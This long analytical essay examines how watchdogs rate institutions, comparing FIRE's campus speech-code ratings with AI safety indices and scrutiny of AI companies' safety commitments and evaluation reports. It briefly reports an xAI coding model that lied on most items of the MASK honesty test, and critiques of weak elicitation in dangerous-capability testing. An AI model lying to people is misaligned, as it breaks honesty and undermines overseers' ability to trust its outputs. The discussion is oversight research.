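Suppose an invented institution, Alder College, has four speech policies. A watchdog gives a policy 2 marks if it protects speech, 1 if it is vague and 0 if it clearly restricts speech. The policies on protests and posters get 2 each. The harassment policy gets 1 because it leaves a key term undefined, and the email policy gets 0 because it bans "offensive" messages. Three expert reviewers read the same documents and give the college a B, a C and a D, which average to a C.

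| Way of combining | Result now | If the college repairs only the harassment policy | If it repairs only the email policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst policy decides | Red | Red | Yellow |
| Simple average | 63% | 75% | 88% |
| Expert judgement | C | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers |

FIRE uses the first method to assign its red light. Under this method, the college's lawyer knows that the rating cannot improve until the email policy changes. But a college with four restrictive policies would get the same red light as Alder, and would still have it after fixing three of them.

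With a simple average, the college gets credit for each improvement to its policies. It can also raise its score by 12 points with an uncontroversial edit to the harassment policy while leaving the email ban in place.

Expert reviewers can consider facts that the other methods miss. If Alder had used the email policy against the student newspaper, reviewers could treat the policy as much more serious than a forgotten rule. But the college cannot predict which repair would change their minds.

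Only the worst-policy method shows from the result alone what to fix first. It works for FIRE because a college can reasonably be expected to have no seriously restrictive policies. It would be useless with SaferAI's criteria because all 12 companies would fail, as each scored between 0 and 10 percent on processes for finding new kinds of risk.

The other methods can also show an institution what to fix if the watchdog explains each mark. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 marks. A panel can give precise advice too. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI could do by amending a document. Its recommendation that Mistral "improve weak safety benchmark performance" is much less specific.

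### Weights, disagreement and decimal places

Any set of weights can be criticized as arbitrary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the weights that SaferAI used in an earlier round. Risk identification made up 25 percent of the total score, and finding unknown risks made up 20 percent of that. The company's internal work counted for 70 percent of the unknown-risks portion, and a sound method counted for 70 percent of the internal work. The method was therefore worth about 2.5 percent of the total score, while covering the risks already described in the literature counted for 5 percent. Someone who thinks unknown risks are more dangerous could reasonably reverse those weights.

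SaferAI says the weights reflect its assessment of what matters most for managing risk. That doesn't show the weights are right, but anyone can test how much the ranking depends on them, because Stelling and colleagues publish each company's score in all four dimensions. If governance counted for half as much as each of the other dimensions, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, 33 percent to 32. No change in those four weights could put Cohere above either company, because it scores lower in every dimension. The ranking is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's framework is more complete than Cohere's, but not that it is more complete than OpenAI's.

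Counting every mark equally still gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Wang and colleagues have seven indicators on public reporting and two on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, so public reporting has three and a half times as much influence on the total. When they instead average across the eight commitments, counting each equally, Microsoft passes Google, 74 percent to 72. The Institute's reviewers also have to weigh indicators against each other, but readers cannot see or test their weights.

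Scorers deal with disagreement in different ways. Wang and colleagues had two people score everything separately and reported how often they agreed. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This process helps consistency, but people who review an existing score may be drawn towards it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorers. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could choose different scores, and say they published their reasoning so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

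The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. According to its report, reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had disclosed little about whistleblowing. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported. All three companies received an F for governance, but readers cannot tell from the grade alone whether the panel was nearly unanimous or badly split. The Institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. It could show how much reviewers disagreed, without identifying anyone, by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

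Small differences between final scores are not very reliable. Z.ai, for example, scores 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had given Alibaba Cloud a C instead of a C-, its overall score would have risen by just over 0.01, enough to close the gap. Scorers try to limit false precision by using coarse marks, such as the 1 or 0 used by Wang and colleagues or SaferAI's seven levels, but averaging many coarse marks again produces scores that look more precise than they are.

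Letter grades hide the decimals but exaggerate small differences near the boundaries. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in the summer edition, with a score 0.02 below the C+ cutoff. A watchdog could report such a result as "on the border between C and C+" and treat companies as tied when one reviewer changing a score could reverse their order.

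## Gathering evidence from outside the institution

A watchdog can read what an institution publishes, but to learn more it has to ask the institution, find staff who will talk, or run its own tests. Nearly every institution publishes policies. Leaks and independent tests cover far fewer institutions, but they give better evidence of what those institutions do.

### Published policies and their earlier versions

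A published policy shows only what the rules say on the day someone reads it. Institutions edit their web pages, so a watchdog also needs dated copies of each policy.

In February 2025 Google deleted the passage "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons, from its AI Principles. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the older page. According to Shacknews' *Google removes pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, the Washington Post found the change using a copy saved by the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages. Such copies prove that the words were there on one date and gone by another, but they do not show who removed them, why, or whether Google then did anything differently.

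An institution's own list of changes is a poor substitute for saved copies of earlier versions. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 and described the changes in an appendix, but Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the list was incomplete. Among other changes, OpenAI stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use). According to *Fortune* (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

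Watchdogs can also easily miss a document. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic answered that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete also had to clarify that a marked-up PDF, linked from Anthropic's version history, discussed the change. It had questioned Anthropic before publishing but did not learn of the PDF that way. Part of the finding still held, because the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy lacked.

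Comparing dozens of policies by hand every week is impractical, so some watchdogs use a policy-change monitor. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes The Midas Project's monitor, Watchtower, as a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Monitors generally download each policy page on a schedule, save a dated copy and compare it with the last one. eric-mc2's *Terms of Service Tracker* explains that a monitor for terms of service also uses Internet Archive copies and rates how significant each difference is. The rating is needed because formatting updates also show up as differences, as watthem's *Building tos.watch* points out.

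Software can find a deleted sentence, but a person has to judge whether the deletion weakens a commitment. Finding violations takes even more human work, because the policy may not have changed. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. Someone had to compare the framework with the test result to notice the conflict. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

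### Questionnaires and silence

A questionnaire lets a watchdog ask every institution about the same unpublished facts. On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to the nine companies in its index. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing policies, and others covered external testing, the companies' internal use of their own models, and their safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

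xAI had answered for the previous edition, in December 2025. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the participation of five companies in that edition "a win for transparency". The number was still five in July, although the index had grown from eight companies to nine. Since xAI had dropped out, at least one other company must have started answering.

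The Institute publishes companies' answers in full, so a journalist or former employee can later contradict a false one. Until someone does, the answer shows only what the company was willing to say.

The case for lowering a company's score when it leaves questions unanswered is that companies could otherwise choose which questions count. Suppose a watchdog asks ten yes-or-no questions, and a company answers yes to six and leaves four blank because the true answer to each is no. If the watchdog ignores the blanks, the company scores 100 percent, while a rival with the same practices that answers all ten honestly scores 60 percent.

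If the watchdog counts each blank as a no, both companies score 60 percent. But so does a company that could have said yes to all ten questions and withheld four answers for security reasons. The watchdog could instead publish a range of 60 to 100 percent, which the company can narrow by answering.

The Future of Life Institute gives its survey a separate indicator. This is a fair way to penalise companies for not answering, provided that graders do not also treat silence as proof of bad practice on other indicators. That is hard to avoid, and the Institute says it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work because companies control what they disclose.

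Mistral, one of the four companies that did not answer the survey, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. It argued that businesses using its models can build in whatever safety controls they need. The graders would have been more likely to consider this objection to the standard if Mistral had made it in the survey.

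### Asking signatories to account for a pledge

Direct questions work best when they concern a particular promise. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord in Munich, making eight commitments on deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, later checked what the companies had reported. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) lists three chances they had to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Center in December.

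The Center has published its correspondence with Ellen Schrantz (2025) of Amazon and with staff at other companies. On 18 December, it told each company which of the company's statements it already had, and asked for specific actions under each numbered commitment, with links to evidence. It allowed about four weeks for replies. It gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but that date was a Thursday, and Arm, the chip designer, had to ask which day it meant.

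The replies varied widely. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered within three hours with a link to its latest elections update. Google went through the separate White House commitments one by one, but for the elections accord only referred the Center to its existing progress report. Amazon replied twelve days late with a general statement about responsible AI that did not mention elections. A watchdog that publishes such letters in full lets readers see whether a company answered the question.

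Twelve of the 27 companies replied to the Center, while 85 percent gave Warner some information. A senator is harder to ignore than a nonprofit, but Warner also asked first, so some companies may have felt by December that they had already answered. Either way, a watchdog may learn more by getting an official to ask its questions.

The Center's scoring shows how a failure to report can look like a broken promise. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that its lowest rating meant "Commitment not met or no information provided". Companies that submitted no report accounted for 65.5 percent of those ratings. Anthropic received one because its letter to Warner covered seven commitments but left out public education. The Brennan Center (2025) rating sheets shorten the label to "Commitment not met", and one company receives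 it eight times in a row, each time with the reason "No submission".

Two of the Center's other rules made the result fairer. It did not penalise Zefr for failing to answer Warner, whose office had never contacted the company. It also gave each company a composite score based on its best report for each commitment, so a company that had told the senator everything did not lose points for ignoring the Center. But "no information" would have been a more accurate label for most of the low ratings, as it would have been for the zeros that Wang and colleagues gave for weight security. The exception is the accord's commitment to transparency, since a company that reported nowhere had given the public little reason to think it was keeping that commitment.

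### The right of reply

A watchdog that finds an apparent breach should put it to the institution before publishing. The institution may correct a mistake, and if it offers a defence, the watchdog can check that defence against later events.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers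 that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

The timing supports that inference without proving it, but Google's first answer was specific enough to check against internal records. Without the question, Google would not have had to say which model it was using.

### Staff, leaks and independent tests

Staff can describe what happens inside an institution, which is why the Future of Life Institute uses investigative journalism alongside company documents. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI responded that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such accounts were not very fair. A watchdog could settle the matter with the start and end dates of each round of testing, but only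 OpenAI has all of those dates.

Even insiders may have incomplete information. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. One person's account is therefore weak evidence that something never happened, though it can be strong evidence of an event the person witnessed. An internal document is even better evidence if the watchdog can confirm that it is genuine and final.

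Sources also take risks. OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project. According to Frank Landymore of Futurism, Johnston said the company asked for the name of every former employee the group had spoken to. Fewer people will talk to a watchdog that cannot protect their names, so it should keep as few records of its sources as it can.

Independent tests let watchdogs check an institution's conduct without relying on anyone's account of it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested systems from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and tracked what the systems refused to write about. They found that repeated testing could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. But the method works only on products outsiders can use, and a change in refusals could be a side effect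 of retraining rather than a change in policy.

### When documents are the only evidence of conduct

Most scores still rest on documents, but readers often take them for scores of conduct. FIRE's green and red lights rate only a college's written rules, and FIRE says people regularly ask how a college can have a green light after a notorious act of censorship, or a red one when nobody there has ever been in trouble. FIRE handles individual cases separately. It has defended a law professor at Emory University, which has a green light, and says Emory suppressed the professor's academic freedom.

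Watchdogs can rate colleges on their rules alone because anyone can read a speech code and see whether it restricts speech. But the value of a company's account of its own safety testing depends on whether the company did what it describes. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. The Brennan Center made the same assumption about the elections accord. It recommended that signatories to future accords pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts.

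A report can be truthful and still fail to support its conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used tests for dangerous capabilities to argue that their models were not too dangerous. His main complaint was that the companies seldom explained how they got from the results to the conclusion:

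- **OpenAI** reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on one that the test was nearing its limit, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but not what result would show that they had crossed the line.
- **Google DeepMind** said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area. It gave results from six multiple-choice tests, without comparing them to human performance.
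- **Anthropic** said that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its thresholds for concern, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests decided the matter. It noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

Stein-Perlman's second complaint was about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model too few tools or attempts will underestimate it. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when METR, an independent evaluator, tested it. Anthropic had cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, and he replied that it should have explained why. Google DeepMind raised a score on its own test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts.

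He acknowledges that he picked the elicitation examples himself, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, and that some of the companies' choices may be better justified than their reports suggest. His argument shows that readers could not tell from the reports whether the models were safe, not that the models were dangerous. The comments under the post include no identifiable reply from the three companies. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that models do much better on short tests than on long real-world work. If so, a model could pass many tests and still be of little practical help to an attacker, but Anthropic would need to make that case in its report.

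By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in some of its tests, so the criticism may now fit Anthropic less well. The Institute was still asking Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds.

A watchdog can score this kind of reasoning without access to the model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports with the STREAM reporting criteria. Reports by outside evaluators need the same scrutiny, since *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

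### Two gaps between a promise and its purpose

Organisation scholars call a mismatch between what an institution says and what it does "decoupling". Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this definition was too narrow and distinguished two gaps. The first is between policy and practice, when an organisation does not follow its own rules. The second is between practice and goal, when it follows its rules but they do not achieve their purpose. For example, a college might abolish its speech code and never punish anyone for speaking, but students could still keep quiet for fear of their classmates. Similarly, an AI company might run its promised filter on every request and still fail to stop a determined attacker.

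A watchdog needs evidence of particular actions to find out whether practice matches policy. At a college, that evidence means disciplinary files and correspondence. FIRE has sued the University of California, Los Angeles, for public records. At an AI company, it means dated test results, the record of who approved a release, and outside checks that the promised safeguards were running at the time. A few well-chosen cases can prove a breach, but showing that a company generally complies requires a representative sample or an auditor with wide access.

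To find out whether the practice achieves its goal, a watchdog has to compare outcomes with and without it. It could survey students before and after a college changes its rules, asking whether they hold back their opinions, and compare the answers with those from similar colleges that changed nothing. AI developers need experiments because they cannot wait for catastrophes to happen before measuring outcomes. Researchers could give some novices a model with its safeguards on and others only ordinary internet access, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon.

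Rules that make compliance easy to check can widen the gap between complying with a standard and achieving its aim. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) discusses this problem in social and environmental standards. For example, a standard that required every AI developer to run the same twenty tests would be simple to verify, but a developer could pass all twenty and miss a danger that appeared only in its newest model.

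## Getting a written policy changed: the campus speech ratings

FIRE has rated the written rules of American colleges for twenty years, and its reports contain the longest series of documented policy changes of any of these watchdogs.

### Twenty years of ratings

In its first report, for 2005–06, FIRE reviewed 334 colleges. It gave 229 of them a red light, 91 a yellow light and only 8 a green light, and left 6 unrated because they openly put other values ahead of free speech. Many of the rules it quoted were very broad. Jacksonville State University in Alabama could punish students who "offend" anyone on its property, and William Paterson University banned "behavior that annoys".

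All the figures in the table are FIRE's, but those for 2009 are taken from Minding the Campus (2008), those for 2017 from Schaffhauser's *Annual FIRE Survey Finds Improvement in College Free Speech Policies* (2016), and those for 2020 from The Daily Wire's *More than 6 million American college students denied free speech rights*.

| Report | Red | Yellow | Green (number of colleges) |
|---|---|---|---|
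| 2006 | 68.6% | 27.2% | 8 |
| 2009 | 74.2% | 21.4% | 8 |
| 2017 | 40% | 53% | 27 |
| 2020 | 24.2% | 63.9% | 50 |
| 2024 | 20% | 65.4% | 63 |
| 2025 | 14.7% | 68.8% | 73 |
| 2026 | 13.2% | 69.4% | 76 |

The number of red lights fell from 270 in 2009 to 65 in 2026, even though FIRE was rating 129 more colleges by then. Adding colleges with good rules would lower only the percentage of red lights, not their number.

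The decline stopped for two years. FIRE gave 94 colleges a red light in 2023 and 98 in 2024. It attributed this largely to colleges' "continued maintenance of overbroad policies on harassment", but keeping an old policy does not by itself add a college to the total. The increase must have come from new rules, newly rated colleges or a stricter reading of old rules.

Most colleges that improve stop at yellow. In the 2025 report, FIRE counted 26 colleges that had left the red group, and only Louisiana Tech reached green. A college's worst policy decides its rating, so it has to fix every policy FIRE faults to reach green. The remaining problem is often a harassment policy. LaPlante (2026) reports in *Free speech policies* that FIRE faults all 15 of Michigan's public universities on at least one item in that category. A yellow light is still a serious criticism of a public university, since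 FIRE considers most yellow-light policies unconstitutional.

Some colleges have improved little or have regressed. FIRE's first report quoted rules from 13 red-light colleges, and four of them (Caltech, Macalester, Furman and Saint Cloud State) also had red-light ratings in 2025.

### How FIRE gets a clause rewritten

FIRE first quotes a rule, then names the court ruling or promise that the rule violates. In March 2014 it singled out a Western Kentucky University policy against emailing material "reasonably likely to be perceived as offensive or disparaging of others" on grounds such as race or sex. It reminded Dartmouth College of the college's own statement that censorship "is not compatible with the goals of Dartmouth".

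FIRE also offers the college replacement wording for the clause. It publishes a model code of student conduct and a set of model speech policies, and its policy reform team works with administrators on their revisions. The College Fix reported that McNeese State asked FIRE for recommended wording after FIRE criticised the university's equity policy in September 2018.

Once the college changes the rule, FIRE re-rates it and publicises the result. A better rating also raises the college's place in FIRE's separate College Free Speech Rankings, which combine student surveys, recent controversies and written policies into a score out of 100. According to FIRE's *Methodology*, a green light adds five points, a yellow light subtracts five, and a red light subtracts ten.

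FIRE keeps checking colleges that have already earned a green light. When the University of Tennessee banned the use of its network to "demean" others, FIRE contacted the university. The university revised the rule and kept its rating, according to FIRE's *University of Tennessee Acts to Preserve Free Speech on Campus*.

The Western Kentucky rule was a "Speech Code of the Month", a title FIRE gives to one especially restrictive policy each month. The university dropped the wording and its rating moved from red to yellow, although FIRE's *Western Kentucky University Revises Speech Code of the Month Policy* notes that the student government had also condemned the rule. Florida Atlantic University replaced a ban on "racist" or "religiously intolerant" speech within weeks with a paragraph encouraging students to be civil. It was the third monthly target in a row to respond that fast, according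 to FIRE's *Florida Atlantic University Revises 'Speech Code of the Month'*.

Those announcements don't include a success rate, and in December 2020 FIRE conceded that "our words often go unheeded". Some of the successes are also smaller than they look. After Southwest Minnesota State University deleted a "cultural intolerance" policy and lost its red light, its dean, Scott Crowell, said, "We didn't change it because of what FIRE did." He said the policy was out of date and nobody had taken it off the website. But he also said that when FIRE notified the university, "we went out, found it, and had IT scrub it", as The College Fix reported. So FIRE does seem to have caused the deletion, but the university said it had already abandoned the rule. By 2025 the university had a red light again.

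### Warning administrators that they could be sued

In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down Temple University's sexual harassment policy, and FIRE used the ruling to warn public-college administrators that they could be personally liable for speech codes. Public officials can usually avoid paying damages out of their own pockets unless they have violated a "clearly established" right, a protection called qualified immunity. FIRE (2009) wrote to 266 public colleges, sending most of the letters by certified mail so that administrators could not later claim ignorance. William Creeley, who signed the letters, told Schmidt (2009), in *Group Tells Public-College Presidents They May Be Personally Liable for Speech Codes*, that FIRE would then be able to say administrators had been warned and should have known.

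Ada Meloy, general counsel of the American Council on Education, which represents colleges, replied that most campus policies were lawful and that the limits of acceptable speech are not always easy to define. She also said she did not consider FIRE "a disinterested observer". That objection is fair, since FIRE helps to organise lawsuits against the policies it rates, but a court can check FIRE's legal claims.

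FIRE sent another 296 letters in December 2010. In the copy addressed to Ohio State University, FIRE (2010) listed two decades of court defeats for speech codes, warned of punitive damages, and enclosed a guide to correcting common drafting mistakes. Its main example of this risk was a Georgia case in which a judge had denied immunity to a university president. That case was under appeal and concerned a student expelled without notice of the charges or a hearing, which is a much more obvious reason to hold a president liable for damages than leaving a bad policy in a handbook.

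The results were modest. In 2012 FIRE's *Progress in the Long War Against Campus Speech Codes* reported that thirteen more colleges had dropped their red-light rules since the previous September, and named twelve, all public. FIRE said that many of the changes had followed the letters, while others involved a Speech Code of the Month or close work with administrators. Ten of the twelve improved only to a yellow rating, and two of those, Lewis-Clark State College and the University of Washington, were rated red again in 2025.

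In PJ Media's *College Censors, Get Ready to Open Your Wallets* (2010), a FIRE officer estimated that at the existing pace public universities would be rid of red-light codes by 2027, and presented the threat of personal liability as a way to speed this up. In 2026 about 37 of 379 public universities still had a red light. By this rough benchmark, the decline has been no faster than the officer expected without FIRE's letters, though it might have slowed if FIRE had not sent them.

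### Dartmouth's revisions

Dartmouth, a private college in New Hampshire, has held all three ratings. It had a red light until 2005, when its speech code became an issue in an election for trustees. FIRE corresponded with the college and one of the trustees, according to FIRE's *A Huge Victory for Free Speech at Dartmouth*. The college's general counsel then confirmed in writing that nobody could use the old documents to support a complaint about "the content or viewpoint of controversial speech". Dartmouth took the documents off its website, and FIRE gave the college a green light.

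In 2013 Dartmouth introduced a system for reporting "bias incidents". According to FIRE (2024), students could report one another for "joke telling" and "stereotyping", and administrators could investigate and discipline them. FIRE objected, but Dartmouth kept the system, and in November 2015 FIRE lowered the college's rating to yellow.

Dartmouth's next problem was its computer-use policy, which banned "offensive" or "hateful" posts. FIRE named the policy its Speech Code of the Month in January 2018. That September, the college's chief information officer, Mitchel Davis, told a local newspaper, "They're right about that," and promised new language. But Dartmouth took almost two more years to remove the last of the old wording, according to FIRE's *Dartmouth revises one restrictive speech code, yet concerns remain*. Its rating then rose from red to yellow.

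Three yellow-light policies remained: the bias system and two harassment policies. Dartmouth defined sexual harassment as including conduct "sufficiently severe or pervasive to deny or limit" a victim's ability to take part in its programmes. FIRE wanted the Supreme Court's 1999 test, which requires conduct to be both severe and pervasive. It argued that "severe or pervasive" let the college punish a single remark. It also objected that the definition did not depend on how a reasonable person would see the conduct, so an unusually sensitive listener could decide what counted as harassment.

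Sian Beilock became president of Dartmouth in 2023, and the college revised all three policies. Students can still report bias and receive support, but under the new policy the college will not investigate or punish protected speech. FIRE announced Dartmouth's green-light rating on 16 September 2024 and listed press contacts for both organisations.

The new reporting process may not solve the whole problem. According to the text in FIRE's *Student Affairs*, a response team reads every report and, "when appropriate", offers to meet both the person affected and the person accused. FIRE rates this text green, but argued in its 2025 report that even a team with no power to punish may make students more cautious about what they say.

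The upgrade also came less than five months after police arrested 89 people at a pro-Palestinian protest at Dartmouth. In The Dartmouth's *FIRE improves Dartmouth’s ‘speech code rating’ following changes to College speech policies* (2024), an alumnus who had contacted FIRE to dispute the new rating said Beilock was creating "an atmosphere of a little bit of fear". Sergei Kan, an anthropology professor, agreed with FIRE because he thought free speech does not entitle students to break college rules.

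Dartmouth had placed 224th of 251 colleges in the rankings earlier that month. FIRE calculated that a green light would have put it 107th, so rewriting three documents would have raised it 117 places without any change in students' survey answers. According to FIRE's *Dartmouth College*, it reached 35th of 257 in the next edition, after it had also adopted a policy of institutional neutrality on political questions.

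### Other explanations for the decline

Court rulings alone did not eliminate speech codes. FIRE told President Obama that restrictions had increased between 1989 and 2008 despite ten federal decisions against them, according to Campus Safety's *Advocates Ask President Obama to Help Fight Unconstitutional Speech Codes*. Suing a particular college is much more effective. In HuffPost's *My Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee*, FIRE's president says that all 56 concluded suits ended in a ruling that protected speech or in the repeal of the code. The group Speech First sued the University of Houston over a harassment policy whose examples included "denigrating jokes". The university amended the policy three months later and agreed in a settlement to keep the new version, according to AlterNet's *Settlement with conservative free speech group forces University of Houston to keep* (2022).

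Public universities also heard from Congress. In August 2015 Bob Goodlatte, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked about 160 that had red lights what they were doing to change their policies. He wrote again to 33 that had not answered, according to FIRE's *House Judiciary Committee Sends Follow-Up Letter to Unresponsive ‘Red Light’ Public Colleges*. The share of public universities with red lights fell from 79 percent to 34 percent over the nine years to FIRE's 2017 report. FIRE gave Goodlatte's first letter too much credit for this fall, since the share had already dropped to 57.6 percent by the 2014 report.

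FIRE also rated private colleges, to which neither the First Amendment nor Goodlatte's letter applied. Between the 2014 and 2017 reports, the share rated red fell by about 24 percentage points at public universities and by less than 3 at private ones. Legal and political pressure therefore probably caused most of the drop at public universities in those years, although Goodlatte took his list of recipients from FIRE's ratings. Since then, the red share at private colleges has fallen from 59 percent to 24.6 percent, which fear of a First Amendment lawsuit cannot explain.

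Federal rules on harassment have pushed colleges both to tighten and to loosen their speech restrictions. In 2016 FIRE complained that a growing number of colleges were adopting new restrictions under pressure from the Department of Education. In 2020 the department required colleges to use the Supreme Court's narrower definition for sexual harassment. Colleges may therefore have made some of the revisions FIRE had long wanted just to comply with the law.

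A watchdog that persuades a state board to change its policy can avoid negotiating separately with every campus. FIRE upgraded several Massachusetts colleges because the state's Board of Higher Education removed troublesome definitions and examples of harassment from its policy on equal opportunity and discrimination. But a board cannot fix rules that a campus has written for itself, and two public universities in Massachusetts, Westfield State and the University of Massachusetts at Lowell, were still rated red in 2025. Five public universities in the same Minnesota state system were also rated red that year, so the system's central policies would be a sensible place to look.

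FIRE itself attributes the most recent changes partly to political pressure. Ryan Ansloan, who wrote the 2026 report, said that state legislatures, President Trump's reelection, and the federal investigations, lawsuits and changes in research funding that followed had prompted many colleges to review their rules. LaPlante quotes FIRE's view of government action: "Some of these actions have been positive; many have been negative." A law professor credited the Trump administration in The Washington Times (2025), but Louisiana Tech's president told the newspaper that state and federal pressure had not prompted his university's changes.

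The timing limits how much of the improvement Trump can explain. Schaffhauser reported the drop to 40 percent in December 2016, before his first term began, and Dartmouth earned its green light two months before his reelection. His second term could account for some of the fall from 72 red lights in 2025 to 65 in 2026, but several of the colleges that improved had also worked closely with FIRE.

### Objections to the ratings

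The most detailed early criticism came from Jon Gould, a scholar who had studied hate-speech rules at 100 randomly chosen colleges. He found that 23 percent had rules inconsistent with the First Amendment, but only 9 percent had unconstitutional rules, because the First Amendment does not bind most private colleges. FIRE's first report had given red lights to 69 percent of the colleges it rated. Gould accused FIRE of confusing statements of hope with enforceable rules, treating sexual harassment policies as speech codes, and quoting out of context. For example, FIRE had criticised a University of Michigan statement that people "should not be unwittingly exposed to offensive material" but left out the next sentence, which said individuals must be allowed to choose what they wish to access.

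FIRE's *Gould's Methodological Critique* replies that FIRE examined more colleges and more kinds of policy. The larger sample is a weak argument, since 100 colleges chosen at random are enough to distinguish 23 percent from 69 percent. The wider range of policies is a much stronger one. A college can punish a student for a joke under a harassment policy or a computer-use rule as easily as under a hate-speech code, and FIRE noted that six of the seven federal rulings on speech codes since 1989 had struck down a harassment policy. It also argued that a reassuring sentence in a policy does not make an unlawful rule lawful, because students still do not know what the college will punish. Part of the gap may be due to changes over time, since Gould's figures described colleges in 1997.

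Other critics object that FIRE ignores how colleges use their rules. Dickinson College in Pennsylvania got its red light for a single policy on responding to bias incidents. Its president, John E. Jones III, challenged anybody to produce "any evidence that we have misused the speech code", according to The Dickinsonian's *Admin challenges red rating from free speech group* (2024). FIRE answers that a broad rule can deter students from speaking even if nobody enforces it. That is plausible, but reading the policy cannot confirm how it affects students' behaviour. Dickinson still had a red light in 2026, according to Jessop's *Two universities get 'green light' for free speech codes* (2026).

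A college can also get a red light for a reason unrelated to what its rules say. FIRE gave Lake Superior State University one automatically because its student handbook was behind a password. FIRE argues that applicants and their parents need to see the rules before choosing a college, but "unavailable" would describe the problem more accurately than a colour that usually means censorship.

Charles Walker, a retired lawyer, criticized the wider College Free Speech Rankings. He argued that political protest is meant to disrupt, and that heckling and pressing administrators to cancel an event are protected speech, yet FIRE marks colleges down for both. He compared FIRE's idea of proper protest to "a polite debating exercise". His objection also matters for the speech code ratings, because a college that wants to rise in the rankings can combine good written rules with harsh treatment of protesters.

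### Better rules and students' experience

Students became much more pessimistic about free speech while the written rules were improving. In a Knight Foundation and Ipsos poll of more than 1,000 students, only 37 percent said free speech was secure, compared with 73 percent in 2016 (Palmer 2026, *Survey*). Over the same decade, the share of colleges with a red light rating fell from 49.3 percent to 13.2 percent.

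This does not show that the revisions failed. National politics and the campus protests could have made students more pessimistic regardless of the written rules, and the poll does not compare colleges that changed their rules with those that did not. Students can also silence one another, which a college cannot fix by editing its harassment policy. FIRE's own survey found record shares of students saying it was acceptable to shout down a speaker, block entry to a speech or use violence to stop one.

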